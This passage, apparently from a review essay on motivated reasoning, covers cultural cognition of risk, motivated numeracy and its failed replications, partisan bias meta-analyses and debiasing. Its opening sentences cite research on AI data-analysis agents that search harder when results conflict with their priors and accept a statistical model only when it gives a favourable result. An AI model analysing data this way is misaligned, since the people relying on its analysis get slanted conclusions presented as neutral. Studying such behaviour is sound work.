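A record of each step in a person's reasoning would provide more direct evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which applies this idea to AI systems that analyse data, proposes two signs of motivated reasoning: searching more when results conflict with the agent's prior, and treating a statistical model as correct only when it gives a favourable result. Kelly's argument could excuse the extra searching, but choosing a method by its result is much harder to excuse.

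### Accepting weak evidence for welcome conclusions

The Bayesian defence mainly aims to explain why people are hard on unwelcome evidence. In *Believe What You Will*, a University of British Columbia dissertation, Jettinghoff (2025) argues that this defence overlooks how easily people accept weak evidence they like. In four studies, people judged whether pieces of information counted as evidence. They were more willing to count an anecdote or a single non-expert's opinion if it supported what they preferred to believe.

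Greater trust in a congenial source does not by itself refute the Bayesian account, since the believer in the worked example also came to trust the study more. But Jettinghoff asked participants whether the information was evidence. That depends on its likelihood ratio, which was the same for the doubter and the believer. Someone who thinks one patient's story is not evidence of whether a drug works should think so whether or not the patient recovered. The finding is therefore harder to explain by priors alone, although some participants may have taken "evidence" to mean information they considered true.

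Jettinghoff also asked people whether emotional and social goals should influence what they believe. Those who approved showed a self-serving bias in later tests, and those who disapproved did not. A difference in priors doesn't obviously explain this pattern. In two final experiments, even people who said that beliefs should follow the evidence were more willing to count a favourable anecdote as evidence when Jettinghoff gave them a moral motive.

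## Cultural cognition of risk

Cultural cognition is the thesis that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. On issues like guns or taxes, people have both party loyalties and long-held beliefs, so experimenters can hardly tell which makes someone distrust a study. A technology that most people have never heard of allows a cleaner test because few people have old beliefs about it, and the best-known experiment on cultural cognition used nanotechnology.

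The thesis goes back to *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Douglas and the political scientist Wildavsky asked how people decide which dangers to worry about, since nobody can attend to all of them. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, one of their cases was a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but treated only barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as dangers to act on.

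Douglas and Wildavsky argued that groups choose which dangers to worry about in ways that support their way of life. People have a stronger reason to blame and restrain someone who breaks their rules if they believe he also puts everyone in danger. They therefore notice the dangers of conduct they disapprove of and overlook the dangers of conduct their way of life depends on. On this view, disputes about pollution are partly about how people should live. Serious air pollution would justify restricting industry, so people who admire business have a reason to doubt that it is serious, and people who see industry as a source of inequality have a reason to believe that it is.

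But even if a belief would help a group, that doesn't explain why any member comes to hold it. Douglas and Wildavsky tried to answer this objection, as Kahan recounts in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Kahan and his collaborators instead looked for psychological processes in individuals and wrote new questions to measure people's values.

### The two worldview scales

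Douglas classified societies by two features, which she called grid and group. Grid is how far rank, sex, age or descent determines what a person may do. Group is how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. Kahan and his collaborators turned each feature into a scale with opposite worldviews at its ends. People say how strongly they agree with statements like these:

| Scale | Worldview | Sample statement |
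|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy to egalitarianism | Hierarchy | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
| Hierarchy to egalitarianism | Egalitarianism | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |
| Individualism to communitarianism | Individualism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Individualism to communitarianism | Communitarianism | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

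Each person has a position on both scales. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the Marlboro Man, the cowboy in the cigarette advertisements, who resents outside interference but expects his ranch hands, wife and children to keep to their roles. The theory predicts that he will dismiss environmental risks and that an egalitarian communitarian will take them seriously.

Wildavsky's student Karl Dake had earlier measured each worldview separately, so the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory made no clear prediction about what such a person would fear. Kahan's scales rule out this combination, and Americans answer the items on each scale fairly consistently.

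### Why people might adopt their group's beliefs

Kahan's main mechanism is identity-protective cognition, in which people unconsciously fit their beliefs to those of the groups that matter to them. For example, imagine a man who works in an oil town where everyone he knows doubts climate change. If a bad climate policy would cost him $50,000 over his life, and his opinion has a one in ten million chance of changing the policy, then being wrong about the climate costs him half a cent on average. If he tells his friends that they are wrong, he may lose their trust, which is worth far more to him. Kahan therefore calls cultural cognition "an integral component of human rationality" rather than a bias. But everyone has to live with the policies that result when millions of people reason this way.

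The argument applies only when a belief about risk is a sign of loyalty, and only a few beliefs are. Hardly any American would lose a friend by disagreeing about the safety of medical X-rays, for example. Kahan accepts this and holds that Americans of every cultural identity trust scientists on most questions.

It also depends on mistakes doing little harm to the people who make them. That is plausible for climate change but not for an infectious disease, since someone who underestimates the disease may catch it. Yet Cheng, Taber and colleagues (2023), in *The associations of cultural worldviews, political orientation, and trust with COVID-19 risk*, found that worldviews predicted Americans' beliefs about COVID-19. In samples of 1,667 and 404 adults, more individualistic people and more hierarchical people considered the disease less severe, and more individualistic people also worried about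 it less. So cultural cognition may occur even when mistakes are harmful, or people may not have felt that their own mistakes were dangerous.

There is little direct evidence on whether people adopt beliefs to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. The best indirect evidence concerns white American men, who rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. Kahan and his collaborators reasoned that hierarchical white men had the most to lose if people came to see industry as dangerous, because their status came from positions of authority in it. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, the extreme skepticism of these men accounted for the whole difference between white men and everyone else on environmental risks. This fits the theory, but the men were protecting the standing of their work rather than their friendships. They also differed from other people in many ways that the survey may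 not have measured.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on gun control in which the people who were best with numbers were the most divided. This result doesn't fit the rival explanation that ignorance causes cultural conflict over risk.

### The nanotechnology experiment

For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 American adults online in December 2006. More than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Everyone read a short, neutral definition. About 1,500 people then said whether they thought the risks or benefits of nanotechnology were greater. The other 350 read two more paragraphs, in random order, before answering the same question. One listed possible benefits,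 such as faster computers, better medical treatment and cheaper energy. The other described possible risks: some of the materials might be harmful to breathe in, and invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy.

The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Worldview | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
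|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists when given only the definition, but clearly less favourable when given the information. The average across all participants hardly changed.

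The effect looks much larger in the published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). In the figures Kahan reproduces from it, 61 percent of both groups thought the benefits outweighed the risks before receiving information. Afterwards, 86 percent of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that holds people's earlier familiarity with nanotechnology constant. In the table's averages, which come directly from people's answers, each group moved by only 0.16 points. Those averages are also imprecise, because the people who received information, about 350 in all, were divided among four worldviews. The experiment is good evidence that the groups moved apart, but 86 and 23 percent probably exaggerate how far.

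Most experiments that measured opinions directly have not found that mixed evidence polarizes people, so this result needs explaining. Participants may have diverged because they had to weigh risks against benefits, which depends partly on values. Someone who cares a lot about privacy will consider an invisible monitoring device a greater harm than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on all the facts.

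People who know nothing about nanotechnology may also have relevant beliefs about technology in general. Suppose one reader thinks six in ten past warnings about new industrial materials proved right, and another thinks only one in ten did. Neither has an opinion about nanotechnology until they read a warning that it might be harmful. The first should then give that warning a 60 percent chance of being right, and the second 10 percent. Their worldviews may have influenced how they remember the past warnings, but they can disagree without either of them misjudging the new information.

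### What the result implies for new technologies

If people have not yet made up their minds about a technology, similar poll answers from different groups are weak evidence that the groups will continue to agree. An average can also hide a growing division, as it did here.

Polls of people who already know about a new technology are also a poor guide to how others will react when they learn about it. Among participants who received no extra information, 81 percent of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits were greater than its risks, and 17 percent thought its risks were greater. Among those unfamiliar with it, the split was 47 to 40 percent. But giving unfamiliar people information did not change their average opinion. Some researchers had concluded from similar polls that the public would become more favourable as it learned more.

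People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, especially if they were hierarchical. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* concludes that commentators had confused cause and effect, since people who already like technology are more likely to learn about it.

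The experiment shows that people with different values can react differently to the same introduction to a technology. Whether these reactions grow into a lasting public dispute depends on later events. Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become divisive, as nuclear power had, but said that this was not inevitable. Nanotechnology never became a major political controversy in the United States.

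### Who counts as an expert

Most people can't assess the evidence on climate change or nuclear waste themselves and have to rely on experts. In 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published an experiment on how people decide who counts as an expert. They asked participants to imagine that a friend wanted to buy a book about climate change, nuclear power or carrying concealed handguns, and wanted to know whether its author was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert". Each author had a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants then read an excerpt, assigned at random, in which the author said the risk was either high or low.

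The author's position strongly affected whether people considered him an expert. When the climate book's author said the risk was high, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians considered him an expert, but only 23 percent of hierarchical individualists did.

The same credentials therefore carried very different weight, but the difference doesn't prove that anyone reasoned unfairly. A fair reader can lose trust in an expert who says something she finds improbable, just as she can with a study. Suppose she is 95 percent sure the risk is low. She also thinks 70 percent of such professors are reliable, meaning they are right 95 percent of the time, and the rest pick a side at random. If the author says the risk is high, she should lower the chance that he is reliable from 70 to 31 percent, and could reasonably tell her friend not to trust him.

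If she instead starts out 95 percent sure that such a professor is reliable, she should still be 78 percent sure of it after he contradicts her, and should accept him. So whether the participants were biased depends on how much trust the author's record deserved and on how they became so sure of their own views. They may have become so sure because of their group, but the experiment didn't test this.

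A person can judge individual experts fairly and still misjudge what experts as a whole believe. Suppose 72 of 100 scientists say a risk is high and 28 say it is low. A reader who thinks it is low remembers all 28 who agree with her but only 18 of the other 72. Judging from those 46, she will conclude that 61 percent of scientists agree with her.

The same researchers also asked a large representative sample of Americans what most scientists thought about climate change, nuclear waste and guns. Whenever the National Academy of Sciences had taken a position that didn't suit a group's values, members of that group tended to misjudge what scientists believed. Both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians did this, so people on each side seem to have thought that scientists agreed with them.

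A near-unanimous consensus should be harder to miss. If 96 of the 100 scientists say the risk is high, the same reader remembers 24 of them and all 4 of the others, so she will see that most scientists disagree with her. Telling people how many scientists agree should help even more, because they can't dismiss the scientists one at a time. Van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that Kahan's theory predicts such messages will polarize people further, and that this prediction has mostly failed.

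An experiment on the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, also suggests that people use an expert's apparent values to decide whom to believe. Kahan and his collaborators divided 1,500 Americans into three groups. One group received no information, another read arguments for and against the vaccine, and the third read the same arguments from fictional professors whose photographs and book titles suggested particular worldviews. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed most when each heard the argument they were inclined to accept from a professor who seemed to share their values. They disagreed less when the professors swapped sides. Participants may have been protecting their place in a group, or they may simply have trusted people like themselves to be honest and well informed.

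### Effect size, party and trust

Critics of cultural theory have long objected that worldviews explain little. In the 1990s, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that they often accounted for no more than about a tenth of the variation in how people rated risks. At a tenth, if answers on both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of people with above-average individualism, for example, would be less worried than average, compared with 40 percent of the rest. A difference of that size matters in a large population, but it is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

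Defenders can reply that most other personal characteristics are weaker predictors. In *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, Hornsey, Harris and colleagues combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. They found that values, ideologies, worldviews and political orientation predicted belief in climate change much better than education, sex or experience of extreme weather. But political orientation is one of these better predictors, and critics suspect that the worldview scales largely measure the same thing.

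The items give some grounds for this suspicion. One statement on the individualism scale is that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money, and agreeing with it comes close to saying that one opposes environmental regulation. In the nanotechnology experiment, the views of liberals and conservatives also moved apart after they read the information. But so did the views of hierarchical individualists and hierarchical communitarians, and a single left-right scale doesn't easily explain a division between two hierarchical groups.

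The COVID-19 surveys are a more recent test of the same question. Political orientation no longer reliably predicted any of the beliefs Cheng and colleagues measured once they controlled for worldviews, but worldviews still predicted several of them after they controlled for political orientation. This favours the defenders, but a long questionnaire about values may capture a person's politics more accurately than a short question about ideology, and so predict beliefs better even if both measure the same thing.

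In those surveys, worldviews had their effect partly through trust. More individualistic and hierarchical people trusted sources of information less, and people with less trust considered the disease less severe. *Science literacy or value predisposition*, a combined analysis of studies on nuclear energy, likewise found that trust and perceived benefits substantially influenced how risky people thought nuclear energy was. Kahan can reply that worldviews determine whom people trust, as the HPV experiment suggests. But people may also have learned whom to trust from experience, and these explanations are hard to tell apart using surveys.

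### Outside the United States

Kahan's team developed the scales by interviewing Americans, and Mary Douglas complained that they had an American feel, particularly in how they described hierarchy. Kahan expects the scales to perform poorly if researchers simply translate them. A Swede and an American with similar values may understand a statement about American welfare cheats differently. Kahan also doesn't expect the same disputes in every country, since guns, for example, have a different history in England than in the United States.

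This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can change both the questions and the risks from country to country, they need to say in advance which values should go with which fears. Otherwise they could find some value that goes with some fear in almost any country.

In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues gave 515 Beijing residents items from Dake's and Kahan's questionnaires. The answers fell into four dimensions rather than the two in Kahan's scheme. This suggests that Kahan's two scales don't describe everyone's values, though it doesn't refute the broader idea that values influence fears.

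Some international evidence supports the broader idea. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* draws on a survey of 150,000 people in 142 countries. People in more individualistic countries considered everyday risks less likely, even after the analysis accounted for their own experience of those risks. But Kahan's theory concerns disagreements within a society, and differences between countries could have other causes, such as better hospitals or safer roads.

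### Why most risks don't divide people

The theory also seems to predict too much conflict. If people readily fit their beliefs about risk to their group's values, far more risks should divide the public than actually do. Kahan has come to regard this as a defect, which he, Jamieson and colleagues set out to remedy in *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus*.

"Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus" proposes that a risk becomes divisive when people link it to an existing cultural conflict. They do this through "antagonistic memes", which are arguments or images that make a position on the risk look like an attack on one group's way of life. In the paper's experiment, messages that connected Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes, with climate change or illegal immigration divided people who had otherwise responded to it in much the same way.

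This account would explain why nanotechnology never became a political controversy, since few people had linked it to one. It is also easier to test than the original theory, if researchers identify the divisive messages before they see whether opinion divides. If they look only afterwards, they will probably find some, because almost any disputed risk attracts insults from both sides.

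## Whether ability or political side makes the bias worse

In surveys that Kahan and colleagues cite in their paper on gun control, the Americans who understood the most science were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused public disputes over risk. The surveys don't show that understanding science makes anyone more biased, because people who follow a controversy closely may learn both the science and their own side's arguments. Political knowledge may also matter separately from reasoning ability. The most politically knowledgeable students in Taber and Lodge's studies were consistently biased, perhaps because they saw at once which side an argument helped.

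To test ability itself, researchers need a problem with a right answer that able people usually find when politics isn't involved.

### A table that misleads

Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw the results of an invented study. In one version, researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

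| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 got better, or 75 percent. Of the 128 who didn't, 107 got better, or 84 percent. The cream can seem to work because 223 is about twice as large as 107 and much larger than 75, the number of people who used the cream and got worse. These totals are misleading because many more people used the cream than went without it.

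Other participants saw the same four numbers as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns now showed the number of cities where crime fell or rose. In both versions, the experimenters swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. Across all versions, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

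In one version of the gun table, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban. At first glance the ban seems to work, but crime fell in a larger share of the cities without one. A liberal who supports the ban gets the answer she wants and has no reason to check it. A conservative who opposes it has a reason to look again, and if he is good with numbers he will find the mistake. When the headings are swapped, the liberal has the reason to look again. Kahan and colleagues therefore predicted that numerate people would be more divided than others, because they are better able to find the mistake when they want to.

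The results fitted this prediction. On the skin cream data, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75 percent of the top tenth in numeracy got the right answer. On the gun ban data, only 57 percent of the top tenth did. The next table gives estimates from a statistical model of how much more likely, in percentage points, a highly numerate person (seven questions right on the test) was to read the gun data correctly than a less numerate person (three right) with the same politics.

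| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 | +11 |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 | +3 |

The estimates have margins of error of 16 to 20 points, so the two on the right could easily be zero. Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer was congenial, but there is no sign that it made them less accurate when the answer was uncongenial. Numerate partisans were further apart than less numerate ones because those who liked the correct answer found it more often.

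Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the evidence for what Kahan and colleagues call motivated numeracy. Its margin of error is 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

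This task avoids one problem with ratings of study quality, because a fair reader should give the same answer about what the table shows whether or not she believes the result. But prior belief could still influence who checks their answer. A numerate woman who expects gun bans to work might look again at a table that surprises her, even if she has no party loyalty. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured people's politics but not their beliefs about gun bans.

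### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2017, the psychologists Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* that they had failed to replicate the effect in a study of 55 people, few of them conservatives. Kahan objected that the study was too small to show whether the original result was right, but that readers would still count it as a failed replication. Sloman conceded that the sample was "wildly smaller" but replied that each participant had done more tasks, and that the results showed a systematic pattern in the opposite direction. *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces their emails.

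Kahan's complaint was fair. The original experiment, with 1,111 people, measured how much more divided numerate people were, with a margin of error of 16 points. If 55 people had each answered one question, the margin would have been about 72 points. Asking each person several questions reduces it, but a few dozen mostly liberal participants still provide little evidence about how numeracy affects the two sides.

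Other early attempts reproduced the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) list four papers that did so in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Kahan co-wrote one, which had 1,596 participants, and an Australian team wrote another, which replaced gun control with climate change.

Connor and colleagues asked 746 people, most of them British, to judge from a table whether a strict immigration policy reduced or increased radicalization among immigrants. Participants' worldviews influenced which tables they read correctly, but this influence was neither stronger nor weaker among numerate people. Connor and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could have missed a small effect. Their numeracy test may also have been too easy for the very numerate to stand out. Participants averaged 5.4 correct answers out of seven,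 compared with 3.7 out of nine in the original experiment. All participants had spent ten minutes researching medicine or immigration policy before they saw the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, used a much larger sample of about 3,000 people. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the analysis that gives the result they like. They found no general tendency for numerate people to be more biased. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a later paper that Persson co-wrote, treats this as a failure to find the effect, while other researchers call the result mixed.

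Kahan had also argued that a fair replication needs a sample that represents ordinary Americans, because people who volunteer for online studies may differ too little in numeracy or politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) met this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* by recruiting 2,355 people from a randomly selected panel of Americans. One of the original experimenters had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The numbers were the same as in the original experiment.

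People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate than others, and their advantage was almost the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, less numerate people showed more bias. Accuracy was 19 points higher for answers that suited them among people below the median in numeracy, compared with 2 points among people above it. That difference could be due to chance, as could a hint on taxes of the original pattern, in which more numerate people showed more bias.

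Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants beforehand for their position on the issue, which let them partly separate belief from political identity. Participants were 6 points more likely to be correct when the answer matched what they already believed, and 8 points more likely when it suited their political identity. Neither effect depended on numeracy. By contrast, Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), which used an online sample of 1,000 American adults, found that numeracy increased the bias when they classified people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they classified them by politics. If that result holds up, the extra division among numerate people comes more from defending their beliefs about guns than from party loyalty.

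Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Their count makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because it leaves out two of the successes that Connor and colleagues list and includes the study of 55 people among the failures. The two large tests designed to check motivated numeracy, by Persson and colleagues and by Stagnaro and colleagues, give a better reason to doubt it, since neither found it in general. The effect may still occur on particular issues or at particular times, but the general rule that better reasoners are more biased is probably wrong.

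The evidence doesn't show that ability protects people from bias, either. In the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, but whether a result suited their views affected their accuracy about as much as it affected everyone else's. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* similarly reports that more numerate people made smaller errors, but its evidence on whether they leaned less towards their own side was inconclusive. A numerate person's reading of a table therefore deserves more trust than other people's, but it may still be biased by her politics.

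### Liberals and conservatives

Ditto et al. asked 951 visitors to a moral psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Partisans on each side said it described the other side much better.

Some psychologists expect conservatives to be more biased than liberals, because conservatism tends to go with a preference for order and certainty and a dislike of change. Others expect both sides to be equally biased, because everyone has core beliefs to defend, though the two sides may defend theirs on different issues.

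The meta-analysis by Ditto et al. directly compared liberals and conservatives across 51 American experiments, in which more than 18,000 participants judged nearly identical information that either suited their politics or didn't. Both groups judged information more favourably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

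If judgments follow a bell curve, both figures mean that people would rate about 60 percent of congenial items above average, compared with 40 percent of uncongenial ones. Liberals and conservatives would differ by less than one percentage point.

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that the experiments could not show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. Researchers had mostly chosen their topics for other purposes, and had tended to pick issues on which both sides had strong and opposite views. This selection could hide a real difference. Suppose that both sides have something to defend in four political disputes, and only conservatives do in six others. Experiments on the first four could show equal bias, even though conservatives misjudge evidence in all ten disputes and liberals in only four.

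Ditto et al. (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that a fair comparison has to give both sides similar motives, because otherwise it would only show which side cared more about the chosen topic. Similar motives don't guarantee similar bias, because Republicans might rely on party labels while equally loyal Democrats read the details of a policy, or the reverse. Ditto et al. also pointed out that most of the researchers had not set out to compare the two sides and so had little reason to favour either answer. They doubted that anyone could draw up a representative list of political topics.

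This is a good defence of a narrower claim, that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased when the stakes are about equal for both. It doesn't show which side misjudges evidence more often in ordinary life. That depends on the issues in dispute, which change over time.

Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments might not have measured bias, since it can be rational to judge new information in light of one's existing beliefs. Ditto et al. replied that they had kept only experiments in which people judged the information itself, and had excluded those that measured only people's attitudes after reading it. They argued that a rational person wouldn't judge a study's validity by whether it fits her beliefs, and that most scientists and laypeople regard doing so as a sign of bias.

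Baron and Jost have the stronger argument here. As the earlier example of the doubter and the believer showed, two fair readers who start from different beliefs can disagree about whether the same study is sound, even if most people think this looks like bias. So if both parties rate congenial studies above uncongenial ones by the same amount, that doesn't prove they are equally biased. If one party's beliefs on an issue rest on much better evidence, it may have good reasons for trusting congenial studies more, while the other party shows an equally large gap out of prejudice.

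The two teams also disagreed about how their own field was biased. Ditto et al. worried that psychologists, most of whom are liberal, are quicker to notice bias in conservatives. Baron and Jost thought the field was too eager to present the two sides as equivalent.

### A test that rivals designed together

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who had published support for three different views: conservatives are more rigid, the two sides are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. A colleague who had not taken a side analysed the data.

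The rivals first had to agree on a measure of rigidity. Psychologists have defined rigidity in many ways, and some questionnaires include political items, so a conservative can score as rigid just by giving conservative answers. The team listed 44 measures and dropped those that any member considered flawed. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

They then tested pairs of opposing political statements on about 2,000 people and kept four pairs that seemed fair to both sides. In one pair, the first statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. For the sources of the evidence, they chose universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

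Participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read that research at one of these universities supported it, and rated it again. The first study had 2,455 participants. The second had 3,726, including extra people from the far left and far right, and presented the evidence as a blog post. Most people in both studies moved their ratings towards the evidence. The table shows how far each side moved on average.

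| | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.4 points | 17.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Study 2 | 14.7 points | 12.8 points | 1.9 points |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. The d was 0.11 in the first study and 0.10 in the second, and Bowes and colleagues report 0.05 for all 6,181 participants together.

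The combined figure is lower than both of the others, probably mainly because the studies had different proportions of conservatives. Conservatives made up 59 percent of the liberals and conservatives in the first study, where everyone moved further, but only 33 percent in the second, so pooling the participants raises the conservative average. The separate results suggest that the real difference is closer to 0.10, which is still tiny.

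With a d of 0.05, a randomly chosen conservative would change his mind less than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 times in 100. With a d of 0.10, he would do so about 53 times. Knowing a person's politics is almost useless for predicting how he will respond to this kind of evidence. A difference of this size could matter if it accumulated over many people and many pieces of evidence, but nobody has shown that it does.

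Extremism was about as weak a predictor as conservatism. People one standard deviation more extreme than average moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less, depending on the measure, while people who described themselves as one standard deviation more conservative moved 0.6 to 1.0 points less. The far right usually moved least, but on economic issues the far left did. When Bowes and colleagues measured conservatism by people's attitudes to particular issues instead of their self-description, it had no reliable connection with rigidity.

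A small change of mind may reflect a strong prior rather than bias. People with extreme politics tend to be more certain of their opinions, which could explain some of their apparent rigidity. The main measure also combined responses to welcome and unwelcome evidence, so a person who resisted both equally would count as rigid without showing any favouritism. The meta-analysis by Ditto et al. measured favouritism itself, but with less carefully balanced topics. Both studies found at most a very small difference between the political sides, so neither side is likely to be much more biased than the other in general.

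The rivals deliberately did not agree in advance how large a difference would support each theory. They agreed on the results but expected other researchers to keep disagreeing about how to interpret them. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference went the same way in both studies, while those who think the sides are equal can point out that it was close to zero. Bowes and colleagues suspect that the differences are larger on issues that matter more to one side, and recommend looking for those instead of asking which side is more rigid in general.

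## What reduces biased evaluation

Neither being good with numbers nor belonging to a particular political side stops people from judging evidence by its conclusion. Psychologists have therefore tried changing how people look for flaws, what they want, how much they think they know, or what evidence they get. Few of these interventions have replicated well. Another approach is to accept that people are biased and organise their work so that the bias does less damage.

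### Less bias and more agreement

People are less biased when their judgment of a study depends less on whether they like its conclusion. Reducing bias may not bring people's beliefs closer together, though it is easy to assume it would. Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, for example, proposed in *Giving Debiasing Away* that confirmation bias contributes to ideological extremism, and asked whether training the public to resist it could make people less extreme.

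Removing a bias might sometimes bring people into agreement, but it can also leave them divided. In the earlier example of mixed evidence, discounting unwelcome studies moved a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty from 80 and 20 percent to 89 and 11. Without the bias, they would have stayed 60 points apart. Removing a bias can even create disagreement. If everyone at a drug company hopes that a new drug works, they may all overrate a promising trial. Once they stop overrating it, the chemists and the physicians may find that they disagree about the drug.

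Agreement can also rise while bias stays the same. A good speaker can win over both sides with a bad argument. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of the audience's own values, and researchers have also tried it on AI. It may gain support for a policy without making anyone judge the evidence more fairly.

### Changing how people look for flaws

In 1984, Lord and colleagues repeated their death penalty experiment with two new sets of instructions. One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror (Mind Hacks, *How to overcome bias*, 2017). The other group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

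The participants who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those who considered the opposite no longer rated studies that supported their views as better, according to *Why won't some people listen to reason?*, an essay on the website LessWrong. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, Lord and colleagues also tried materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, and these helped too.

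The instruction to be fair probably failed because people think they are already being fair. A supporter of the death penalty who has found three flaws in the opposing study has no reason to feel biased, especially if the flaws are real. But she hasn't looked for the same flaws in the study she likes. Telling her to be fair doesn't prompt her to do this, whereas asking her to imagine the opposite result does. Taber and Lodge's students likewise stayed biased after repeated instructions to set their feelings aside.

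The result is hard to explain as participants giving even ratings to please the experimenters, because the instruction to be fair made the experimenters' wishes at least as obvious and had less effect. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations for why the method works in general. People who think of an opposing possibility may settle on a rating between the two, or they may feel less sure and move toward the middle of the scale. Either would make ratings more even without making anyone better at spotting flaws. Exactly equal ratings may also be an overcorrection, since a fair reader can have good reason to trust a surprising study less.

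The two experiments had only 150 participants in total. Much of the later research concerns a different bias, anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they saw first. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, for example, people who had seen a high initial score rated a supplier 6.21 for cost on average, compared with 5.75 among those who also considered the opposite. They put the chance of using the supplier again at 74 percent, compared with 68 percent. Considering the opposite made no reliable difference to ratings of the supplier's service. These effects are modest, and they are weak evidence about people who care deeply about the answer.

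Ballarini and Sloman tried a more demanding version of the same idea in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, a small study of Brown University students. The students read tables and charts from invented studies, some on political topics such as gun control. One group simply said what the data showed. The other group first compared rival readings of the data, chose the best one, and then answered the question. For the gun table, the rival readings were two misleading comparisons of raw totals and the correct comparison of ratios.

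The next table shows the results. Bias here means how much more often students were right when the correct answer suited their politics.

| | Bias without comparison | Bias with comparison | Correct without comparison | Correct with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate students | 25 points | 3 points | 43% | 68% |
| Less numerate students | 26 points | 11 points | 28% | 13% |

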